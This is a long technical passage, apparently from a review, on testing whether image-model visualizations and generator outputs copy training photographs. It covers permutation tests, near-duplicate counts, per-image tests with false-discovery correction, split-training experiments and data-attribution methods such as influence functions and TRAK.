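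Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, isolate the cause with an even simpler example. They drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional bell curve. Their "generator", which never saw any of these points, drew 500 points from a bell curve with the same centre and 0.7 times the spread. The average distance to the nearest training point was 1.77 for its outputs and 2.14 for the held-out points, and $Z_U$ was −9.8. A generator that stays where the data are dense produces outputs close to real points in general, including the training points.

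Many visualizations probably resemble the output of this narrow generator. A search that maximizes the lipstick score favours the most typical lipstick images, which are close to many lipstick photographs at once. The 2020 test could therefore flag these images as copies when they only resemble lipsticks in general.

### Shuffling the labels

Majhi and Bagchi instead measure whether outputs are closer to the training images than to held-out images from the same source. Their test works as follows:

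1. Take equal numbers of training and held-out images and choose a statistic, such as the share of outputs whose nearest real image is a training image. Compute it.
2. Pool the real images and deal out the labels "training" and "held-out" again at random, in the same numbers.
3. Recompute the statistic with the new labels. The outputs stay as they are.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count the shuffles in which the statistic is at least as high as it was with the true labels.

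With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles at least as high}}{1 + B}$$

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the true labelling, which is one of the possible labellings. If none of 199 shuffles reaches the original value, $p = (1+0)/(1+199) = 0.005$, the smallest value that 199 shuffles can give. If nine do, $p = 10/200 = 0.05$.

The reasoning is that a generator may well prefer the kind of image it trained on, but without memorization it has no reason to prefer particular training images over others that chance kept out of the training set. If someone split the images at random before training, the labels are interchangeable for such a generator and the p-value is exact for any statistic. The results for the bell-curve example show the difference:

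| Generator | $Z_U$ | Relabelling p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times the spread of the data, no copying | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Same spread, no copying | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| 1.3 times the spread, no copying | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Same spread, a fifth of outputs copied | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

By $Z_U$, the narrow generator looks much more suspicious than the one that really copies. Relabelling puts them in the right order.

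For a finished model like Stable Diffusion, there is usually no random split. Majhi and Bagchi instead compared memorized images with similar training images that the model had not memorized, so the p-value is only as reliable as the match between the two sets. As a check, they tested outputs generated from the captions of non-memorized images. Three statistics did not reject the null hypothesis, but $Z_U$ did, so the two sets differed in some way.

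### Counting only near-duplicates

Even an exact test can detect something other than copying. Majhi and Bagchi trained 16 small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, and 13 generators of two other types. The training sets were subsets of CIFAR-10 with 50 to 50,000 pictures. They took 500 outputs from each generator. They counted an output as a copy if its pixel distance to a training picture was less than a quarter of the typical distance between a real picture and its nearest neighbour.

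Four diffusion models, trained on 100 to 500 pictures, produced between 103 and 483 copies each. Another 24 generators produced six or fewer. The remaining generator produced 24 copies and was set aside as borderline.

With relabelling, the nearest-neighbour fraction (the statistic in step 1) detected all four copiers, but it also rejected the null hypothesis for 7 of the 24 non-copiers. For example, a generator trained on 50 pictures produced no copies, yet 83.6 percent of its outputs were nearer to a training picture than to a held-out one. Such a generator has overfitted, so the rejection is correct, but it does not show that any output reproduces a training picture.

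Majhi and Bagchi address this by counting only matches at near-duplicate scale. The restricted count is the number of outputs within the copy distance of a training picture, minus the number within that distance of a held-out picture. A test using this count flagged all four copiers and none of the 24 others. The two statistics disagreed on seven non-copiers, always in the same direction, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.016. The original $Z_U$, compared with the normal distribution, flagged 10 of the 24.

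The comparison somewhat favours the restricted count, because the definition of a true copy uses nearly the same cut-off. A separate, more convincing experiment took a model that copied nothing and replaced some of its 500 outputs with slightly noisy training pictures. The restricted count detected 10 planted copies in every trial, while the nearest-neighbour fraction needed about 50. The restricted count's accuracy still depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.15 of the typical spacing instead of 0.25, it missed one of the four models that copied, and at 0.5 it flagged two models that did not.

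The statistic they recommend comes from topology, the mathematics of shapes and how they connect. One draws a small ball around every output and every training picture. When an output is very close to a training picture, their balls overlap and form a blob. One counts the blobs, subtracts the count for held-out pictures, and adds up the differences over all ball sizes up to the near-duplicate scale. Several copies of one picture form a single blob, so the method can also estimate how many different pictures were copied. For a model with 401 copies of 128 pictures, the estimate was 116. The statistic depended less on the cut-off than the simple count did, but with a random split it flagged one non-copier, about what chance would produce at a 5 percent error rate.

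### Testing one image at a time

The relabelling test applies to a whole set of outputs. Identifying which images a model has memorized requires a null distribution for each image. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) argues that nearest-neighbour tests are poorly suited to this and prefers a score based on leaving the image out of training. Majhi and Bagchi avoid retraining by comparing the suspected image with control images that the model has not memorized.

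Their suspects come from *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024), a benchmark of 3,000 prompts that each make the first version of Stable Diffusion reproduce one of 151 images. To find new prompts of this kind, Hong and colleagues used a program that changed prompts word by word, guided by a signal that predicts memorization. They generated 100 images from each promising prompt, kept the prompts that produced many near-identical images, and looked for the originals with a reverse image search and by eye. They treat a similarity above 0.5 in SSCD, the copy-detection embedding, as a sign of memorization. They also warn that SSCD responds partly to what an image depicts, so some similarity remains even when a generator merely follows the prompt.

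Majhi and Bagchi could still download 61 of the images, which had 1,826 prompts between them. For each image, they took the median SSCD similarity between the image and the outputs from its prompts. They did the same for 300 control images, using 12 outputs generated from each control's own caption. To get a suspected image's p-value, they counted the controls that scored at least as high, added one, and divided by 301.

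Testing 61 images separately at the 5 percent level would produce about three false alarms even if the model had memorized none of them. A standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \cdot \frac{k}{61}$$

It then accepts the first $k$ images. This limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the accepted images, to 5 percent. The limit applies to the list as a whole, not to any single image on it. The procedure accepted 36 of the 61 images.

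Two more obvious null distributions failed. One comes from ranking the suspected image among random images by similarity to the outputs generated from its caption. When Majhi and Bagchi applied this test to 2,365 control images, it produced 596 false discoveries. A caption for a red shoe naturally produces pictures closer to the photograph of that shoe than to random photographs, whether or not the model has stored the photograph.

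The other faulty null distribution comes from pooling single outputs from many control captions and drawing random groups from the pool. Some captions consistently produce closer matches than others, but mixing captions within a group averages out these differences. The medians of the mixed groups had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.050 for groups from a single caption. The null distribution was therefore about a third as wide as it should have been, and the procedure certified 47 images.

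With 61 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/62, or 0.016, so no image can pass the correction unless at least 20 reach that minimum. In this case, 32 did. Adding control captions helped, but generating more than two outputs per caption made little difference.

Some of the 25 images that failed the test may still have been copied. As a group, they were more similar to their outputs than the controls were. The median also misses prompts that reproduce their image only occasionally. When Majhi and Bagchi used the highest similarity instead, again compared with controls, they certified about 46 images. The fixed 0.5 rule flagged 39, so it was not far off for this benchmark, but it gave no error rate.

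The choice also affects how well a remedy seems to work. Inserting random words into the prompts reduced flagged images from 39 to 22 under the fixed rule, and certified images from 36 to 11. A method that adjusts the prompt's embedding left 21 flagged and none certified. With that method, some prompts still produced occasional copies, but no image's typical output was close enough for the median test to detect.

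### What visualizations would require

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies these tests to visualizations. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (She, Su and Wang, 2026) reports "no preferential closeness to training data" from a nearest-neighbour check, but the check was on the paper's own generator. Work on optimized images has mostly relied on closeness alone, as the 2016 audit by Nguyen and colleagues did.

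*Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) selects the activation maximization results nearest to training embeddings. Results selected this way are likely to resemble training data even without copying, so a test for copying would need to compare them with results selected in the same way for closeness to held-out embeddings. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) measures the distance from a reconstructed face to the nearest training photograph of the same person. This distance can rank reconstruction methods, but without other photographs of the person for comparison, it can't distinguish a copy of a training photograph from a good likeness.

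A relabelling test would need a random split made before training. For example, a researcher could randomly divide ImageNet's roughly 1,300 lipstick photographs into two halves and train the explained network on only one. The test wouldn't work for a network that has already trained on all of them, because there would be no held-out half to compare. The generator that serves as a prior should train on both halves or on neither, so that any photograph it stores is equally likely to come from either half. If the explanations are then closer to photographs in the training half, this suggests that the explained network is responsible.

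Near-duplicates that fall in both halves can hide copying. If a random split puts five of the ten lighthouse frames from the earlier example in each half, a copy of the fourth frame is close to both halves and the test misses the copying. To prevent this, one would have to keep near-duplicates together in both the split and the shuffles.

The searches also have to find enough different photographs. If a unit has stored one photograph and 500 searches all return it, that photograph keeps the label "training" in half of the shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.5 no matter how many copies there are. If the visualizations copy $k$ different training photographs and no held-out ones, all $k$ keep their label in about one shuffle out of $2^k$, so the p-value falls below 0.05 only when $k$ is at least five. The test could therefore show that a network's visualizations include copies, but not that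 a particular unit stores a particular photograph.

Researchers would run independent searches for many units from different random starts. The p-value would still be valid if the searches influenced one another, because the shuffles do not change the outputs, but near-identical results add little evidence. A restricted count based on a copy-detection embedding instead of pixel distance would be equally valid and less likely to miss displaced copies.

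For a single unit, the per-image test is a better model, provided that the controls go through the same selection. If an auditor picks the closest of 650 training photographs for the suspected unit, each control score must also come from the closest of 650 photographs, in a case where copying is impossible. Repeated searches for one unit tend to produce similar results, which can also make the null distribution too narrow here. Running a few searches on each of 300 control units would therefore be far more useful than running 300 searches on each of a few units.

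Finally, researchers must decide whether they are testing images or explanations. Suppose each unit's explanation consists of nine visualizations, and an audit flags 94 images. Ninety are real copies from ten units, and four are false alarms from four other units. The false alarms make up 4 percent of the flagged images but affect 29 percent of the flagged explanations (4 of 14). An audit of explanations should therefore compute one score per unit and correct for the number of units. The median over the nine images would detect units whose visualizations are mostly copies, and the maximum would detect units with even one copy.

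A test must also define the suspected source, which may be a group of similar images rather than a single one. Majhi and Bagchi found that Stable Diffusion 2 often copies a layout shared by many product photographs, such as one room with different floors. They certified none of 164 images when they compared each prompt's outputs only with the photograph matched to its caption, yet 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs closely matched some photograph in the candidate set. The procedure selected 189 of 197 prompts when they compared the outputs with all the candidates. The error rate for that result is uncertain because the control captions were mostly about other subjects. A visualization could likewise reproduce the common layout of a group of near-identical photographs, and an audit that compares it with only one original would miss this.

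## Experiments that change the training data

A close match between a visualization and a training photograph doesn't prove that the photograph caused the match. Researchers can test this by changing the network's training data and checking whether the visualizations change too. Each experiment can rule out only the causes relevant to its change in the data, and few published experiments aimed to find copies.

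### Altered photographs and an unchanged generator

Nguyen and colleagues (2016) tested whether the realistic shapes and colours in their images came from the network being explained or from the generator. They trained three new networks with CaffeNet's design, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged the pieces at random for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They then visualized the outputs of all three networks with the same generator, which had been trained on ordinary photographs.

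The visualizations reflected the training data. Output units for ordinary classes often produced whole objects with natural colours and sharp textures, while units for altered classes produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details. Both groups of units belonged to the same network and the generator never changed, so the difference must come from what the units had learned. The generator alone therefore does not determine layout, colour and sharpness, but it could still supply anything that the alterations left intact. For example, testing whether the grass under a synthesized lawn mower comes from the unit would require training a network on lawn mowers without grass.

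The experiment can't separate concepts from copies, because a unit would produce a cut-up object whether it had stored one cut-up photograph or learned what all of them share. But it can help locate the source of a copy, because the generator never trained on the cut-up photographs. If a visualization matched one of them, including the order of its quarters, the copy probably came from the network being explained. Nguyen and colleagues report no such comparison for these networks.

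Nguyen and colleagues also tested why the visualizations for some classes rarely showed a whole object in a standard pose. Dogs appeared as blobs of fur, and a school bus stood off to one side. Either the method could not produce standard views of these objects, or the units had learned from photographs that seldom show them that way. The researchers took five such classes (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest, an African antelope), moved the standard views from each into a separate new class, and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. Visualizations for the new classes showed standard views, such as a whole bus with wheels and windows, while those for the old classes looked much as before. The method can therefore produce a whole bus if the unit learned from pictures of whole buses.

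Standard views made up only 2 percent of the original school bus photographs, compared with 49 percent for the brambling, a bird that the method had drawn well from the start. But the percentage doesn't perfectly predict which classes were a problem, since cups, at 18 percent, were among them and joysticks, at 19 percent, were not.

The split also created good conditions for copying. Two percent of about 1,300 photographs is only 26, so the researchers added modified versions of them to bring the new class up to the usual size, which works out at about 50 versions of each. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports that image generators are far more likely to memorize duplicated pictures, and the same may be true of classifiers. The clear image of a whole bus could show what the 26 buses have in common, or it could be a near-copy of one of them. Nguyen and colleagues did not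 report comparing the image with the training photographs to find out.

### Networks that fit every training photograph

One would expect copying above all in a network that has overfitted. Nguyen and colleagues trained two such networks on small parts of ImageNet and compared them with a network trained on all of it:

| Share of ImageNet | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on held-out photographs |
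|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 79.5% | 57.4% |

All three networks received the same number of training updates, so the first was trained on each of its photographs about ten times as often as the third. The visualizations of the overfitted networks were recognizable but worse. This suggests that image quality partly reflects how well a network handles new photographs, and it shows that the generator also works with poorly trained networks. The researchers, who had set out to test those two points, judged the images by eye and reported no search for near-copies, although copies were most likely in these networks.

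The network's perfect training accuracy means that it labels every training photograph correctly, but the image with the highest possible activation may still look unlike all of them.

Searching for copies would have been fairly easy. If the researchers chose the 10 percent at random, the other 90 percent can serve as held-out photographs for the explained network. The generator had trained on all of ImageNet, so it should not be biased toward either part, and Majhi and Bagchi's relabelling test would apply.

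Nguyen and colleagues also visualized one network every 10,000 updates during its training. Early on, the images for the "swimming trunks" output showed people in front of a blue ocean. They gradually changed, and by about 300,000 updates they showed the garment. The training photographs stayed the same, so an explanation can also depend on the point in training at which someone produces it.

### Planted patterns

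An explanation is easier to judge when we know in advance what it should show. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes a network that researchers trained to follow artificial rules, such as labelling any photograph containing a fork as "cicada". The researchers published 12 of the rules, which are triggered by small patches, image styles or everyday objects, and kept four secret. Entrants in a competition described in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) had to find the secret rules, one of which linked spoons to the label "lawn mower".

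If an explanation of the cicada output shows a fork, it has revealed something the network learned. If there is no fork, the explanation may have failed, or the network may have learned the rule poorly, since the rules for everyday objects worked only 17.6 to 42.8 percent of the time. The benchmark also can't distinguish concepts from copies, because it measures whether people can identify the planted pattern. They could identify a fork as easily in an image copied from one photograph as in an image of forks in general.

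### Two generators trained on separate halves

Training two networks on sets with no photographs in common can test whether an output depends on particular photographs. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues drew two non-overlapping sets of the same size from a collection of celebrity faces and trained a diffusion model on each. They then started both models from the same random noise and compared the resulting images with each other and with the closest training photographs. They repeated this for sets of 1 to 100,000 faces.

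With up to 100 faces per set, each model almost exactly reproduced a face from its own set, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000 faces, the outputs still resembled training photographs but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled photographs in either set.

The second model never trained on the photographs in the first set, so if one of these faces were a stored copy of such a photograph, the second model could only have produced it by coincidence. The agreement therefore shows that the face depends mostly on something the two sets or the two models share, though not necessarily a concept. This is stronger evidence against copying than a large distance to the nearest training photograph, because a distorted copy could also be that far away.

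Two models trained on separate sets of images could agree because both sets contain the same photograph. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 before training, but this filter can miss a mirrored or cropped copy. It can also leave different photographs of the same celebrity in both sets. If each set contained five of the ten lighthouse frames from the earlier example, the models could agree because both had stored the lighthouse.

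The models may also agree because they have the same architecture (arrangement of layers). Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 pictures of a disc that varied in only five ways: its horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. An ideal model would preserve these five variations and remove everything else as noise. The trained model also preserved wavy patterns along the edge of the disc and in the background. These patterns weren't needed to represent the pictures, so they must come from the architecture or the training procedure, and a second model of the same kind would probably have them too.

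In another experiment, Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every face in the same random order. In principle, this shouldn't make the task harder, because a model could put the pixels back in place, but the model performed much worse. Agreement between two models therefore shows that the choice of training photographs matters little, not that either model has learned the true distribution of faces.

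Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, repeated the experiment with two quite different architectures and 30,000 small face images per half. The outputs were similar across halves and across architectures, so a peculiarity of one architecture can't explain all of the agreement. But they found that a simple formula predicts much of it:

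$$x = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1/2}(z - \mu)$$

Here $z$ is the starting noise, $\sigma$ its strength, $\mu$ the average training image, $\Sigma$ a table of how the pixel values vary together, and $I$ the identity matrix, which leaves an image unchanged. The only information the formula uses about the photographs is $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. It gives almost the same image for both halves, and that image resembles those from the trained models. Two models can therefore produce similar images largely because their training sets have the same average and broad patterns of light and dark. This is a much weaker finding than both models having learned what glasses or smiles look like.

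The models agreed much less when the images were deliberately split into halves with different averages or different amounts of variation. Models can therefore disagree because their training sets contain different kinds of faces, so disagreement alone doesn't prove copying.

Models that agree on the overall image can still differ in fine detail. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, found the same agreement with three different training objectives. They then had two models, each trained on 100,000 faces, start from photographs with a little added noise instead of from pure noise. At the lowest noise level, the cosine similarity between the two models' changes was only 0.55. These differences could be traces of individual training photographs or ordinary errors in estimating fine detail from a limited sample.

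In their other test, Pavlova and Wei checked whether a single model had stored its training images. They added noise to an image, let the model remove it, then repeated both steps on the result. A model trained on only ten faces produced nearly the same image both times. Even unseen faces apparently turned into training faces and stayed that way. The two results were much further apart for a model trained on 100,000 faces, which suggests that it had no fixed images to return to.

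### Copying sets in over time

Whether a model copies its training photographs can depend on how long it trains as well as on how many photographs it trains on. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces and compared their outputs throughout training. At first the models produced nearly identical images from the same noise. After a certain point, their outputs diverged, and each model's images became more similar to its own training photographs.

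On CIFAR-10, the number of updates before models began copying was roughly proportional to the number of training pictures. The models had about half a billion adjustable numbers, enough to store their training pictures. By the end of training, copies made up about 1 percent of outputs for the largest training set (16,384 pictures) and up to 100 percent for smaller sets.

Favero and colleagues explain this by separating what a model must learn into two parts. One part describes the data in general and takes the same time to learn whatever the size of the training set. The other pulls nearby images towards individual training images and takes longer to learn the more of them there are. They derived this for a simplified model, but the experiments with large networks show the same pattern.

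Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, consider the delay the main reason large image generators rarely copy, since their training usually ends long before copying would begin. They also found that a common quality measure, which compares the overall distribution of generated images with that of a set of real images, does not detect when copying begins. The distances to the training set and to held-out images remained almost equal as the model went from generating new images to generating copies.

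### What the same design would need for visualizations

None of these studies compared visualizations from networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. A direct test would be to train two classifiers on non-overlapping halves of ImageNet and, for each classifier, search for an image that activates its "lipstick" output. Both searches would use the same starting code and the same generator, which should not have been trained on either half.

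Outputs are the easiest to compare, because outputs with the same label correspond. Hidden units are harder, since the 37th neuron in a layer of one network may not have the same role as the 37th in the other. One would first have to pair the units by their responses to the same photographs.

The two visualizations would also agree more easily than if each search used its own image generator, because both searches can return only images that the shared generator can make. As a control, one could train a third classifier on a set that contains only closed lipsticks. If its visualization still shows an open lipstick, the image probably comes from the generator. A second control would be to train two networks on the same half of the photographs, starting from different random weights. Their visualizations may already differ, so only a larger difference between networks trained on different halves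 would suggest that the photographs had an effect.

### How stored examples give way to shared properties

The toy networks of Henighan and colleagues show how a change in the amount of data can affect what is inside a network. Each of the 10,000 possible properties appears in an example with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so a typical example has about ten. The network computes

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

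where $W$ compresses the input $x$ into two numbers, $W^{T}$ expands these again, $b$ is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training makes $x'$ as close to $x$ as possible.

When the training set is small, a plot of the two numbers for each example shows the examples at the corners of a regular polygon. A plot of the 10,000 properties for the same network shows a disordered scatter, so someone looking for shared properties could easily conclude that the network is disorganized. After training on many examples, the five properties that the network represents form a pentagon, and most examples lie along the same five directions.

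The network began to represent shared properties at about 5,000 training examples. In Adam Jermyn's replication this happened at about 20,000, and neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. Jermyn also varied how rare the properties were, and the networks learned them once each had appeared roughly ten times in the training set, though this pattern was less clear in networks with more than two neurons. At training set sizes between those where the network memorized examples and those where it learned properties, neither formed a clear pattern, and the error on new examples rose before it fell. A unit in such a network might therefore have no simple explanation as either a memorized example or a shared property. Henighan and colleagues expect their account to be too simple for real networks.

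Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, found a similar change in a small network that removes noise from face images. With five training faces, the weights of its hidden units looked like those faces. With 10,000, they reflected general statistics of the data instead. For training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, they proved that the following weights are one stable solution of the training problem, with one column per hidden unit:

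$$W = (r_1x_1,\; r_2x_2,\; \dots,\; r_nx_n,\; 0,\; \dots,\; 0)$$

Each $r_i$ is a positive scaling factor. The proof assumes at least as many hidden units as images and that the images are clearly distinct. It does not guarantee that training reaches this solution.

One can work out what activation maximization would find in such a network. The activation of unit $i$ is $\max(0,\, r_i\,x_i\cdot x)$, where the dot stands for multiplying the two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results. If the overall size of the image is fixed at $\rho$, as in the original method of Erhan and colleagues, this sum is largest when $x$ points in the same direction as $x_i$:

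$$x^* = \frac{\rho\,x_i}{\|x_i\|}$$

The search would return the training face with only its contrast changed. This near-copy would also be the correct explanation of the unit.

The theory predicts that a network trained on uneven data can store examples from rare groups while learning the general properties of common ones. A visualization that shows a concept for one unit is therefore not evidence that other units store no photographs. If classifiers behave in the same way, the first place to look for copies is a class with few original photographs, such as the whole school buses, which had only 26.

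### Whether visualizations and photographs take the same path

Even if a visualization changes with the training data, it may not show how the network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They visualized its class outputs without a generator. They then measured, at every layer, how similar the activations from a class's visualizations were to those from photographs of that class. They scaled the scores so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and photographs of different classes scored 0.

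In the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0. The activations from a crocodile visualization resembled those from crocodile photographs about as little as the activations from photographs of flowers or pizzas do. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore seems to reach the same output for visualizations and photographs by largely different paths.

The low scores also indirectly suggest that typical visualizations from this method are not near-copies of photographs. A near-copy of a crocodile photograph has almost the same pixels, so it should cause similar activations in the early layers. However, the average score could be low even if a few visualizations were near-copies, and a heavily distorted copy might also produce different activations.

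*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports the same problem for ordinary visualizations and a way around it. The search starts from a real photograph $x_0$ and maximizes

$$a(x) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\|$$

where $f_\ell$ gives the activations of one layer and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the image must stay close to the photograph in that layer. With a moderate $\lambda$, the results followed the usual path for their class even more closely than real photographs did on average. But some of this similarity comes from the starting photograph, so a natural path doesn't show that the optimized parts reflect something the network saw in it. When the search started from a picture of an iguana and maximized the "school bus" output, it added bus-like details, although the iguana had suppressed that output.

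Geirhos and colleagues also looked for silent units, which did not respond to any photograph in the ImageNet training set. In three versions of ResNet, another image classifier, between 2.3 and 4.4 percent of the units were silent. Visualizations of silent channels looked just as plausible as those of other channels. These visualizations can't show what a silent channel detects in the training photographs, because it detects nothing in them.

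Geirhos and colleagues, who built the rigged network described earlier, also proved a more general limit. Suppose a viewer knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and knows both values. Without strong further assumptions about the unit, no method of predicting its activation on other images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint between the two values. One has to run a particular training photograph through the network to find out how a unit responds to it.

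## Estimating which training examples an output depends on

Data attribution estimates how much a network's output would have changed if the network had never seen a given training example. Nearest-neighbour retrieval measures only resemblance, which can differ widely from this dependence. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) compared two classifiers that distinguish dogs from fish. For a simple classifier that compares pictures pixel by pixel, training pictures that looked very different from the test picture had almost no influence on the answer. For the neural network Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance, and some of the training pictures that most helped it recognize a fish showed dogs.

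### Leaving one example out

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure counterfactual memorization by how often networks label a picture correctly when trained with and without it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its label, and $h$ is a network that the procedure $A$ trains on either the full training set $S$ or $S$ without $x_i$.

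Computing this directly for a collection of 50,000 pictures would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang therefore trained each network on a random 70 percent of the collection, so that every run gives information about every picture. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet. For any given photograph, about 1,400 of these networks were trained on it and about 600 were not, and its score is the difference in accuracy between the two groups. With groups of this size, a score's standard error is at most about 0.02.

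About 32 percent of the ImageNet photographs scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy on test photographs by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random photographs lowered it by 2.6. The photographs with the highest scores were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled.

Feldman and Zhang also used the same 2,000 networks to estimate how a training photograph affects the answer on a test photograph. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training photograph had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test photograph by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test photographs, of which 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training photograph.

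When the influence was above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from a set of photos taken together. But more than 80 percent of the influences found were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sets. Strong dependence on one photograph therefore doesn't prove that there is a near-copy.

These scores also concern labels. A network can learn that an odd photograph shows a bobsled without storing enough detail to reproduce it.

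Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by training only the last layer on each random subset, using hidden layers already trained on the full dataset. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, they found 38 pictures with scores above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. Most of the memorization must therefore happen in the hidden layers, and a method that examines only the last layer would miss it.

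A method that takes less compute is to count how often a network classifies an example correctly during a single training run. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, report a correlation of 0.85 between this count and a score that requires retraining. The count can be used to find examples that are hard to learn, but not to find which other outputs depend on them.

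### A score for generative models

A generative model has no label to get right, so Gerrit van den Burg and Christopher Williams, in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, use the probability that the model assigns to a picture:

$$M(i) = \log P(x_i \mid D) - \log P(x_i \mid D \setminus i)$$

$D$ is the training set, and each probability is an average over many training runs. A score of 10 means that training on the picture makes it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable. To estimate the scores, van den Burg and Williams split the collection into ten parts and trained ten models, each on all but one part. They did this for ten random splits, so each picture was in the training data of 90 models and left out for 10.

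One criticism of nearest-neighbour checks is that they can easily miss memorization of individual examples. They usually cover a small sample of outputs, which may contain no copy of a memorized picture if the model rarely produces it.

To compare the two approaches, researchers divided each training face's distance to the nearest held-out face by its distance to the nearest generated face. A ratio above 1 would suggest copying. The ratio did not correlate strongly with the memorization score across a collection of celebrity faces.

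More than half of the faces with memorization scores in the top 5 percent had ordinary probabilities, so they were not outliers that the model would rarely generate. Including one handwritten digit in the training data raised its log probability from −178 to −97, about the average for other images of the same digit.

The scores depend on the data set, so there is no general cut-off for a high score. The method also needs a model that assigns probabilities to images. It could test some generators that serve as priors, but not a classifier's unit, which gives only an activation.

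### Influence functions

Retraining thousands of networks is rarely practical. Influence functions use only the finished network to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that training has found the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss (prediction error) over the $n$ training examples.

1. At these weights the average loss has zero gradient, because no small change in the weights would reduce it.
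2. Removing example $z$ takes away its share of the loss, $\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)$. The remaining loss has a gradient of $-\frac{1}{n}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$, so the weights will move.
3. How far they move depends on the curvature, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. If $H$ is the table of these rates, called the Hessian, then the gradient returns to zero after a change of about

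$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

4. To find the effect on an output, multiply this change by the output's own gradient with respect to the weights.

For a visualization $x^*$, the natural output to choose is the unit's activation $a(x^*,\theta)$. Removing $z$ then changes the activation by approximately

$$\Delta a \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta a(x^*,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

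A negative value means that the unit would respond less to the image without $z$, so $z$ supports the explanation.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and training minimizes the average of the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ over 100 numbers $z$. This sets $\theta$ to their average, which is 5. The estimated change from removing a 9 is the gradient of its loss, $5 - 9 = -4$, divided by the curvature, 1, and by the number of examples, 100. This gives −0.04, and the true change is −0.0404. If the data were only 2, 4 and 9, the estimate would be −1.33 and the true change −2. The approximation is poor when one example makes up a large part of the data.

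Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining. The two matched closely for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. Larger networks have more complicated losses with many low points, and their Hessian is too large to compute exactly.

Even an exact value of $\Delta a$ would not fully explain a visualization, because the formula keeps the image fixed, while a search in the retrained network might end at a different image. Near a peak, small changes to the image hardly affect the quantity being maximized, so $\Delta a$ can be a good estimate of the change in the peak's height without showing how the image changes. To find out how the image changes, one could remove the suspected photograph, retrain, repeat the search and see whether the new image still matches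 the photograph.

Training examples with a high loss tend to have more influence on all outputs, so a mislabeled lipstick photograph might rank first for every lipstick image. Computing the same ranking for held-out lipstick photographs would help control for this. A training photograph that ranks high only for the visualization is a better candidate for the source of a copy.

### TRAK and the check against retraining

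TRAK makes this calculation feasible for large networks. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, compute the gradient of each example's output with respect to all the weights, then multiply it by a random table of numbers. This compresses millions of values into a much shorter list while approximately preserving how similar any two gradients are. The scores for all the training examples are

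$$\tau = \phi(x^*)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

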